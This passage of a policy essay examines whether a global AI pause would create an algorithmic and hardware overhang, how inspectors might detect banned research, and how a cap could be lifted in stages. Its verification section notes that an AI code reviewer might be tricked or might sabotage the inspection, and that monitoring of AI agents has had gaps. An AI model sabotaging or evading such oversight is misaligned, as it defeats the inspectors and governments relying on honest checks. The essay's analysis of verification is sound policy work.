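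In a longer pause, labs might also buy fewer chips, because a cap on capability would limit their revenue. Labs get most of their money from investors, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and investors might become more cautious if they expected the pause to last. Suppose a lab's research computing would have grown 3.3-fold in a year but grows only twofold because of the pause. The lab ends the year with 39 percent less research computing than it would have had, a loss larger than its gain from the cancelled run. A short pause with a known end date would discourage investors much less, so slower chip buying would offset less of the gain from the freed chips.

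### A shift towards efficiency

A pause could also force developers to get more out of models of the permitted size, and they might find improvements they neglected while compute was growing. Barnett considers this plausible, and expects strict caps to favour innovations that take little compute to develop and suit smaller models.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that recent algorithms may favour large runs because developers were planning for large runs. If so, the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale reflects developers' priorities and doesn't show how much progress was possible. A cap would give developers more reason to look for methods that work below it. The same reasoning suggests that they would lose interest in methods that only work above the cap, unless they expected it to end soon. Most of the redirected progress under a FLOP limit would therefore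 be used during the pause and add little to the overhang.

People often cite DeepSeek as proof that scarcity encourages invention. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet DeepSeek produced models close to the frontier. Barnett infers from his data that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware.

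The same data make DeepSeek a poor example of research under a strict compute cap. Barnett lists 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, five of which DeepSeek developed itself. Eleven of the other twelve came from outside China, where the export controls did not apply. Four of DeepSeek's own five took roughly 10^23 FLOP each, about a hundred times the GPT-2-sized limit that Barnett considered. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals, but enough for large experiments, and it could study what those rivals had achieved with more. In a worldwide pause, companies would have no such rivals to learn from.

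Developers also probably don't need a pause to make them care about efficiency. They already spend billions of dollars on computing, and a method that halves the computing needed for training lets them train a better model with the chips they have. A pause would prevent them from using more chips instead, so they would probably put some extra effort into efficiency, though nobody has measured how much.

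A more worrying possibility is a new paradigm that needs far less computation. Barnett considers this speculative in *The Closing Window*, but thinks it would be almost impossible to reverse and could make limits on training computation useless. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a milder example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, although the models cost more to run. The move shows that large gains can come from sources other than bigger pre-training runs. But developers made it while they were free to build larger models, so it is not evidence that a ban on such runs would produce more of these gains.

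### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could do much of the research during a pause. A cap on training does not stop anyone from running existing models. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A developer could use its idle training chips to run many copies of its best model as researchers. Barnett warns that if the model could automate AI research, these copies could drive rapid algorithmic progress without any large training run. Restrictions on human researchers would then achieve much less.

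AI companies are already using AI more in their own work. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate.

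They also estimated whether this help is enough for AI progress to keep accelerating on its own, with no growth in human labour or in the computation used for training. A pause would come close to those conditions. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. In recent years, research effort roughly tripled each year, and so did algorithmic efficiency.
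2. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the index.
3. To keep up the pace without other inputs, those 7 points would have to triple research effort again, which takes roughly 15 percent more research productivity per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025. Even if productivity really rose fourfold and those 16 points account for all of it, each point raised productivity by only 9 percent. A gain of 7 points would then increase research effort about 1.8-fold instead of threefold. By these estimates, AI researchers would keep improving algorithms under a cap, but more and more slowly.

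That conclusion could soon be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort each point adds, and they expect the figure to be rising. METR's finding that AI had already considerably sped up progress at Anthropic supports that expectation, although Anthropic's computing and staff were growing at the time. The calculation also ignores growth in the number of AI copies doing research. If chip production continued during the pause, labs could run more AI researchers every month even if each one became no more capable.

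Running more copies of an AI researcher does not speed up progress proportionally, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this effect, so doubling research output less than doubles the rate of progress. AI researchers also need chips for experiments, and those chips cannot run more copies at the same time. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, a lab could have any number of AI researchers and still be limited by its compute for experiments.

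A cap on capability prevents developers from using better algorithms to train AI systems that are better at research than those they had when the pause began. Under a cap on FLOP, they can use each new method to train a more capable model within the limit, then use that model to help develop the next method. A government could go further and restrict what existing models do, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it stopped its own most capable models from using tools. Such a rule would be hard to enforce outside large, known data centres because, as Scher notes, AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

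How much algorithms improve during a pause therefore depends on when it begins. If it begins while AI systems still depend heavily on human researchers, companies cannot greatly increase their research effort just by running more copies of those systems. If it begins after a model can do most AI research by itself, the main limit on algorithmic progress is the supply of chips for running copies and testing their ideas.

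## Could inspectors detect forbidden AI research?

A government could ban algorithmic research to keep an overhang from growing. Critics argue, in the third premise of the overhang objection, that outsiders cannot see the work well enough to stop it. They are mostly right about a single small experiment, but an organised research programme is easier to find because it needs staff, money and larger test runs.

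### What a ban would cover

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that shows what a ban might look like. The United States and China would lead it. Besides capping training runs and controlling chips, it would cover four kinds of research:

1. training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
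2. methods for training AI outside monitored facilities, for example across many small sites;
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international technical body would sort this work into banned research, which every member state would have to prevent, and controlled research, which would stay legal but monitored. Scher's 2026 paper on verification calls the banned category "restricted research." Member states also could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Otherwise, a company in one country could hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would be exempt if it did not advance general capabilities.

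The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it necessary here because, as methods improved, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller chip clusters. A single invention can also equal years of ordinary progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress.

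Even after finding a research project, inspectors would have to decide whether it was forbidden. For example, a new way of filtering data for a medical model might also improve general-purpose models. The treaty's technical body could revise the definition of forbidden research as the field changed, but Scher leaves open what that definition should be.

### From one experiment to a research programme

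About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft treaty would also allow such clusters, since people could keep up to 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities. One or two researchers could therefore use legal hardware to do banned research, and inspectors would probably learn of it only if someone talked or published.

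Testing whether an idea works at larger scale takes more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026, *How to Catch a GPU*) think that satellites and other methods could find most data centres of 10,000 H100 equivalents or more, if the owner has not tried to conceal them. Below that size, detection quickly gets harder. For concealed sites, they cannot rule out that some of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents would go undetected. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

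Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million untraced. This puts a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

A site too small for satellites to find reliably could still do serious research. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, which they call optimistic, 1,000 H100s could do the computation required for the most compute-intensive innovation on Barnett's list in under five days. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP, at the upper end for frontier models in 2025, would take them more than three years. A hidden laboratory of this size could therefore improve algorithms for a long time, but to use them in a frontier model, its owners would need a much bigger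 hidden site or time on a large data centre that inspectors already watch.

### Three kinds of violator

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The most dangerous is a government running a secret project with good security and perhaps hidden data centres. Other countries may not know the project exists, so their main problem is finding it.

Established AI developers, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, have the skills to make fast progress, but they are known to authorities and generally obey the law. The treaty would let them keep serving existing models, so inspectors would need to confirm that nobody there was also doing restricted research.

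Academics and small groups might also continue forbidden research, perhaps because they object to the ban in principle. They are hard to find but have few resources. Scher expects that if they make progress at all, it will come slowly, with contributions from many people, or through a new paradigm. Those who publish their results or organise events would reveal themselves to inspectors.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

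Scher lists 28 mechanisms, which he selected from a larger set and ranked informally by cost and benefit. They fall into four groups. Asterisks mark the five that he does not count as verification in the usual sense, because they prevent or discourage violations without revealing them.

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews with researchers and officials; international search warrants and inspections; public insistence on compliance by leaders*; lie detection; sting operations |
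| Declared high-risk organisations | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; advance registration of research plans; review before publication; education for researchers*; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in AI capability; controlled workplaces |
| Use of declared chips | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of what models do when they run; review of training data; monitoring of chips for forbidden experiments; chips that run only approved models |
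| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research*; preventing the spread of such AI*; security for existing algorithms and data* |

Scher catalogues these mechanisms but did not test any of them on a real or simulated violation. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. Several of the others have obvious weaknesses. For example, scientists have not established that polygraphs can reliably screen people, and a statement signed by five employees would not stop a determined adversary.

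American financial regulation offers a working model for whistleblower rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering anonymity and strong incentives to people who report secret AI projects. The draft treaty would also grant asylum to informants and their families, and void any confidentiality agreement that barred them from speaking. The American rewards come out of fines, but a government that runs a secret laboratory is unlikely to pay a fine, so treaty members would have to fund the rewards themselves.

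Resident auditors would work full-time inside AI companies, much as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI auditor would have a harder job, because a forbidden experiment can look much like a permitted one. Complaints about embedded evaluators' limited access suggest that companies may also resist, though a treaty could legally require them to give full access.

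AI-assisted code review could check far more material than human auditors. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only signs of restricted research, so that foreign inspectors would not see trade secrets. Developers already use similar tools to find bugs. But inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI. The AI might also be incompetent, or try to sabotage the inspection. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated the readiness of whistleblower channels as high, in-house auditors as medium and automated auditors as low. A low rating meant that not even a working prototype existed. AI systems have improved a lot since then, but proving that a review was complete and honest remains a problem.

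Reviewing large training runs for new methods could limit the damage from research that inspectors miss. If a small hidden laboratory found a much better algorithm, it would probably need a large data centre to use it at full scale. Reviewers there would compare the training code with a list of approved methods and ask where the new one came from. This reduces the reward for cheating during a pause but does not prevent an overhang, because the laboratory can save the algorithm until the pause ends. A government that lifted the cap in stages could keep the reviews going and decide which new methods to allow.

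### How many people would inspectors need to watch?

Scher and colleagues totaled the contributors named in six announcements and technical reports of major models at 2,708. Some leading companies publish no such lists, so the researchers estimated that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know the technical basics of AI. In his 2026 paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

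Governments could plausibly interview and keep track of a group that size. The draft treaty provides for monitoring where researchers work and for interviewing them, with an official from their own country present if that country wishes. If a dozen leading specialists left their jobs for an employer nobody had heard of, an intelligence agency would have a reason to investigate.

Penalties would also make many people stop. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure informal, speculative and dependent on credible enforcement. He reasons that people usually obey the law, that the research would become shameful as well as illegal, and that investors would withdraw. This reasoning is plausible for companies and universities, but much less so for a government's own secret programme, whose researchers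 would have state funding and no reason to fear prosecution at home.

If the guess is right and progress slows in proportion to effort, efficiency would improve by 1 to 12 percent a year instead of tripling. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since the remaining researchers would duplicate less of one another's work. Even so, inspectors could prevent most of an algorithmic overhang without catching every small experiment.

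### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite joining a treaty that banned them. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the treaty took effect in 1975. At about the same time, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of weapons research institutes that were officially civilian. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

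So a programme can be very large and still stay secret for years. Suppose the Soviet programme employed an average of 20,000 people over the 15 years before Pasechnik left. That is one senior defector per 300,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a secret AI laboratory with 1,000 staff would have one every 300 years on average. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad and nobody had promised them rewards. But a closed state could impose similar restrictions on its AI researchers.

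The Convention also had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The draft AI treaty would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council. However, the Council must agree by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still use its intelligence agencies, which the treaty forbids members to obstruct. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse inspections of suspected sites, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

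Visits do not always reveal whether forbidden work is taking place, either. In January 1991, British and American experts toured four institutes of Biopreparat, which was part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet officials denied the weapons work and restricted the experts' access. Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Frontier training needs large numbers of chips, which only a few factories can make and which are easier to trace than anything biological weapons need. But algorithmic research needs far fewer chips than training, and Scher thinks it looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes.

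### Breakout time

Some violations will go unnoticed at first, so other countries need to know how much time they would have to respond. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to go from starting a forbidden effort to having a dangerous model. The idea is familiar from nuclear arms control, where the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. An AI treaty can survive a violation if other members can detect and stop it before the breakout time runs out.

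Secret algorithmic research shortens that time. Suppose a violator gains control of 10,000 H100s and needs a run of 10^26 FLOP to train a dangerous model. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, the run takes nearly four months. If the violator has already found methods that need a third as much computation, the run takes less than six weeks. Other countries get over two months less warning, even though the violator trained nothing large before this run. The example is simplified, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and a violator would also need time to prepare the run and refine the model.

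Breakout time also depends on how good AI is when the pause begins. A violator who starts with stronger models needs less further progress and can use those models to speed up the research. A government could choose the cap by working backwards from the warning time it needs, and lower the cap if someone leaked a major new method.

Scher and colleagues say that dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI. Their treaty therefore depends more on fast detection and on members' willingness to act on what they find.

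### When AI systems do the research

Most mechanisms for finding covert projects rely on research needing people. Human experts change jobs, talk to colleagues and sometimes report their employers. If AI systems can do the work, a secret project needs chips, a copy of a capable model and only a few trusted people. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. Interviews and whistleblowers would then reveal much less, and the search for hidden chips would matter more.

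Inspectors could also monitor what AI models do on declared chips. Software would scan users' requests and the models' answers and tool use for signs of restricted research. AI companies already do something similar to catch people who seek help with biological weapons. But a user can disguise a request, and running a model takes so few chips that inspectors could be highly confident in the method only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster.

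Chips could also be restricted to approved models. Inspectors would then need a way to show that an approved model cannot do AI research, but current tests cannot establish a reliable upper limit on what a model can do. Scher compares such chips to the technology meant to prevent people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

It would be better to stop such models from being built, or at least from spreading. Scher gives the example of a treaty that limits computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and requires a finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. Companies would have to protect the weights of existing models from theft, and he doubts they could keep out a well-resourced state.

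These precautions work best if governments take them early. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. A year later, METR found that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests that this is changing. People still direct the research at Anthropic, so a covert project would probably need some experts for now.

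AI systems that do research are easier to police than human researchers in one respect, because inspectors can record everything a model does on a monitored chip. Monitoring a person that closely would be intolerable. The records have to be complete, though, and OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in 2026 had gaps.

### Privacy, free inquiry and political liberty

Some critics object to this kind of monitoring even if it works. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a successful global pause would still do more harm than good, because the institutions that enforced it would make permanent worldwide tyranny more likely. For more on that danger she referred readers to Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same debate and was concerned about a pause with no end date. (He is not the Barnett who studied algorithmic innovations.)

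The danger would grow as training became cheaper, because a government would have to watch more people. Inspectors might begin by monitoring a few thousand employees of AI companies and eventually need access to home computers. Belrose also expected a pause to push research into illegal laboratories that cared less about safety than legal ones did.

Supporters of a ban accept part of this. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. But he and his colleagues reply that the present course is more likely than a ban to end in authoritarian rule, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This argument will persuade only people who think such a system is likely to arrive soon and that its owners could control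 it. Scher and his colleagues also propose safeguards, including narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries.

Even well-meaning inspectors would investigate many innocent people. Suppose 30 of 30,000 researchers violate the rules, and a screening test flags 80 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else. The test would flag 24 violators and about 3,000 innocent researchers. Inspectors could use a flag as a reason to look more closely, but it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone.

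American law might rule out some of the restrictions. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that if the government classified AI research as secret, courts would treat this as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and would presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be difficult for an algorithm that is dangerous only in combination with thousands of other advances. The paper cites the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies sensitive nuclear research, as a precedent, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the act's automatic secrecy is constitutional. The government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

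Scientists have sometimes restricted their own publishing. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and others began to withhold papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got a wrong result from similar measurements and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Voluntary secrecy avoids the constitutional problem, but it works only while nearly everyone who could publish agrees to it. AI researchers do not agree that their work is dangerous, and many have a financial interest in continuing it.

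Safety research could suffer too. Belrose considers it almost inseparable from capabilities research, because the methods that make a model follow instructions also make it more useful. She expected officials to review safety projects in case they advanced capabilities, and thought these reviews would slow the projects as much as drug regulation slows medicine. Scher thinks automated screening could make such reviews much faster than those for clinical trials, though he acknowledges it is hard to predict where a line of research will lead.

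Whether inspectors would have to monitor the general public depends largely on how well the research ban works. As long as training a dangerous model takes a large data centre, inspectors can concentrate on a few companies and leave home computers alone. Barnett and colleagues argue that targeted oversight now could avoid the much more invasive measures needed to control dangerous AI after its release. But if secret research or a new paradigm greatly reduced the computation needed for training, governments would have to choose between giving up the pause and imposing the surveillance that Belrose fears.

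## How large would the overhang be when a pause ended?

Belrose calculated that a dollar would buy sixteen times as much computation at the end of a ten-year pause. That figure covers only the hardware overhang. Researchers would also find better methods during those years, and the two gains would multiply together.

### A formula for the overhang

Suppose that the hardware available for training grows by a factor h each year. Algorithms normally become a times as efficient each year, but during the pause they progress at a share s of their usual speed. After T years, the overhang in effective compute is:

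overhang = h^T × a^(sT)

The first term is the hardware overhang and the second is the algorithmic overhang. If s is 0.5, two years of research during the pause achieve as much as one year did before it.

Belrose assumed that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes h equal to 1.32. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.74 over a two-year pause at that rate. If a is 3, a common estimate, the total overhang is about 3 when research runs at a quarter of its normal speed, about 5 at half speed and about 16 at full speed.

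Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each tripling of efficiency adds 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an overhang of 16 does not mean a model 16 times as capable. At that rate, the three overhangs are worth about 7, 10 and 18 points. The largest would be a little bigger than the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8.

Nobody has measured s during a pause, and estimates of a vary widely. If the whole training process becomes ten times as efficient each year, as Ho guesses, two years at half speed would produce a tenfold algorithmic gain instead of a threefold one. Scher guesses that a ban on research would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slows in proportion, s would be at most 0.1. The algorithmic gain after two years would then be at most 1.25-fold if a is 3, and nearly all of the overhang would come from hardware.

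The formula applies to a cap on capability. If the pause capped FLOP instead, developers would use most new methods immediately, so the overhang in the two-year example could be as small as 1.74, whatever the value of s.

Growth in hardware and growth in algorithms may also depend on each other. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which investment in computation also leads to better algorithms, so slower growth in computation slows both sources of progress. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, and showed that in their model the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computation. If this proportionality held during a pause, a lab whose computing grew 1.5-fold a year instead of the usual fourfold would have an s of about 0.3.

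This rule comes from steady trends between 2019 and 2025, and a lab could depart from it for a year or two. The model also excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development through software alone. If that happened during a pause, s could be much higher.

### Better chips, more chips and more spending

Belrose's rate is based on graphics processors from 2006 to 2021. AI chips have recently improved faster. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation between early 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 54 over ten years, compared with 16 at Belrose's rate, although three years of data are a thin basis for a ten-year forecast. The 90 percent confidence interval for annual growth, 36 to 66 percent, implies a ten-year factor between 22 and 160.

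Performance per dollar also improved unevenly, growing by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Over a two-year pause, it would rise 12 percent at the slow rate and quadruple at the fast rate. The hardware overhang from a short pause therefore depends heavily on whether a new generation of chips arrives before the pause ends.

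Price-performance measures what a fixed budget can buy, but budgets have also grown. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing this by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in price-performance suggests that spending on AI chips grew about 1.7-fold a year after inflation. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different periods.

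A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's total if the developer takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown even faster, fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips explain only part of that growth. Developers also bought more chips, and presumably used more of them in a single run or ran them for longer.

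The table shows the overhang after a two-year pause for several rates of hardware growth, with a equal to 3.

| What keeps growing during the pause | h | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, at Belrose's rate | 1.32 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Computation per dollar, at the recent rate for AI chips | 1.49 | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| A lab's computing, at the growth rate of worldwide chip sales | 2.5 | 11 | 19 | 56 |
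| A lab's computing, at OpenAI's recent rate | 4 | 28 | 48 | 144 |

In the first two rows, the developer spends as much on computing for a training run after the pause as it did before. In the third, it expands as fast as the chip market. In the last, it keeps expanding as fast as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, even though it is not allowed to train a stronger model during the pause.

Belrose's figure is therefore too low for a developer that keeps buying chips. At half the normal speed of research, using OpenAI's rate instead of hers raises the overhang from 5 to 48, so critics who worry mainly about algorithms should also consider spending.

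### Would chips keep coming during a pause?

A pause would have only a small direct effect on demand for AI chips. This weakens one possible reply to the hardware argument, which is that companies would make fewer chips and improve them more slowly during a pause. Epoch AI finds that the leading labs do not use most of the world's AI computing, and final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. If the leading labs held half of the world's AI chips and used a tenth of these for final runs, cancelling the runs would free 5 percent of the world's chips. If the world's stock triples in a year, it grows by that much in a little over two weeks.

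Developers could also use the freed chips to serve customers. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development this way in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their illustrative example, a restriction reduces the share of a company's computing used for capabilities research and development from 66 percent to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers.

Recent sales give no sign that demand is weakening. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much computing power as in the second quarter. Google and other buyers use such chips for both training and running models, so the figure does not show how much of the demand would continue during a pause.

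Data centre construction would continue for a while after a pause began. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Many of the sites that opened during a two-year pause would therefore be ones that companies had started before it. Owners could cancel unfinished projects, but they would lose much of what they had already spent.

A long pause could have a much larger effect. Investors pay for data centres partly because they expect stronger models to earn more money, and a cap on capability would keep those models off the market. After a few years, customers might have all the computing power they wanted for using the available models. Chip companies would then earn less and have less to spend on new designs.

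Weaker demand would not reduce every part of the hardware overhang, because it would also lower prices. A developer might then get more computation per dollar even while factories made fewer chips. Some of the new chips might also be suited only to running finished models, and those chips would add little to a developer's capacity for training after the pause.

For a pause of a year or two, the third row of the table seems a reasonable guess, since existing orders and customer demand would keep sales growing. For a pause of ten years, nobody can say with confidence whether h would be closer to 2.5 or to 1.2, and over ten years the gap between those values amounts to a factor of more than a thousand.

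### The overhang and the growth that a pause prevents

A large overhang can sound as though a pause creates progress that would not otherwise have happened. In the formula, it never does. Without a pause, hardware would grow by at least h a year and algorithms by the full factor a, so after T years effective compute would have increased by at least:

growth without a pause = h^T × a^T

If s is at most 1, this is at least as large as the overhang, h^T × a^(sT). So developers who used the entire overhang on the day the pause ended would reach, at most, the level they would have reached without the pause.

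If research slows at all during a pause, developers end up behind where they would have been without one. In the two-year example with Belrose's hardware rate and research at half speed, the overhang is a factor of 5, while growth without a pause would have been a factor of 16. Even if developers could use the whole overhang immediately, they would still be behind by a factor of three, or about ten months of normal progress.

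The result is similar with current growth rates. If training runs grow fivefold a year and a is 3, effective compute rises 225-fold in two years without a pause. A lab whose hardware grows 2.5-fold a year during a two-year pause, with research at half speed, has an overhang of 19. Its effective compute is then about a twelfth of what the old trend would have given, which puts it about 11 months behind. In practice it could be further behind, since labs learn from each large run how to do the next.

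The limit holds as long as better algorithms and more hardware never make a model worse, even for methods that work best at large scale. Such methods can make the jump much bigger than the formula suggests, as in the extreme example by Cunningham and colleagues, but a developer that never paused would have had the same methods and larger runs all along.

Two things could invalidate it. One is that the pause could speed up research and raise s above 1. Developers might move people and chips from training to research, or a shortage of computation might lead someone to a new paradigm. If s is 1.2, the overhang in the two-year example is 24, compared with 16 for uninterrupted growth. The evidence on freed chips suggests only a small boost, so an s well above 1 would probably require AI systems to do most of the research, and to do more of it than they would have without a pause.

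The other is a change in how developers use their chips. The formula measures their available hardware, but they normally use only a fraction of it for any one run. If a company that used to give final runs a tenth of its research computing came out of the pause a factor of three below its old trend, it could make up the difference by giving three-tenths to its first run. It could also use money saved during the pause to rent extra chips or train for longer. A race to be first after the pause would give every developer a reason to do this. The first models might then exceed the old trend, but leave fewer resources for experiments and later models.

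The shortfall may also be larger because AI is already speeding up AI research, so a would probably rise each year without a pause. Developers under a cap on capability lose that acceleration. If s measures their progress relative to the faster progress they would have made without the pause, it should fall as the pause goes on.

### How quickly could developers use the stored hardware?

A growing stock of chips overstates the overhang, which includes only the computing that developers could use quickly. The chips are spread across many companies and data centres, and are already in use. A developer can assign its own chips to training far sooner than it can buy someone else's or build a new site. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that raised the share of its computing used for capabilities from 20 percent back to 66 percent would have 3.3 times as much for that work without adding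 chips.

The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count. Scaling beyond that would take longer, because a developer would have to connect several sites or wait for a new one.

Epoch AI gives two further reasons why training compute may grow more slowly as projects get bigger. Investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see the results before deciding on the next step than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. The time between planning a model and releasing it is also getting longer, since developers now have to buy huge numbers of chips instead of renting a few. Both reasons apply to new spending, so they would do less to restrain a company that had kept buying chips during the pause and had a large cluster ready.

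The larger figures in the last two rows of the table are therefore upper estimates of a sudden jump. Some of that increase would arrive over months or years of buying and building hardware. The algorithmic part could spread faster because new methods can run on existing chips, although developers would still have to test whether they work at full scale.

### Lifting a cap in stages

A government could also prevent a sudden jump by raising the cap gradually. Suppose it lets effective compute rise by a factor k each year, while the level that developers could reach without the cap rises by a factor g. If the overhang at the end of the pause is O, the cap stops holding anyone back after:

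years = ln O / (ln k − ln g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the example of a two-year pause with research at half speed, the overhang is 5, and g is 4 because hardware and algorithms together normally improve about fourfold a year. If the government lets effective compute grow eightfold a year, the gap closes in about 2.3 years. By then the permitted level has risen 125-fold, from 1 to 125, and the level developers could have reached has risen 25-fold, from 5 to 125.

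An eightfold increase is three doublings and a fourfold increase is two, so progress during this exit would run at 1.5 times the normal rate for a little over two years, instead of jumping fivefold at once. At four doublings a year, the gap would close in 14 months.

Belrose objects that even with a gradual exit, available hardware would grow faster than it would have without a pause. This is true if the government wants to close the gap, because the limit's growth rate, k, must then be larger than the normal growth rate, g. But the government could leave the gap open. If it let the limit rise fourfold a year, developers would advance at the normal speed and stay about 14 months behind what their chips and methods allowed, though someone would have to enforce the limit indefinitely.

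Her more serious doubt was political, because she expected the decision about when and how to end a pause to become a partisan fight with little connection to the state of safety research. Progress in countries outside the pause would also increase the pressure on governments to end it quickly. A staged exit gives governments more occasions to yield, since every increase in the cap needs either a decision or a rule that survives the next election. It also strongly tempts companies to cheat. In the example above, a developer that ignored the cap could immediately train with five times as much effective compute as its rivals.

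These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they are untested predictions. OpenAI managed a staged restart in August 2026, assessing research jobs one by one before letting them resume. But a company restarting its own work does not have to win a vote or persuade a foreign government.

### Limits on pace

Some proposals limit the speed of progress rather than stopping it completely. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals of this kind.

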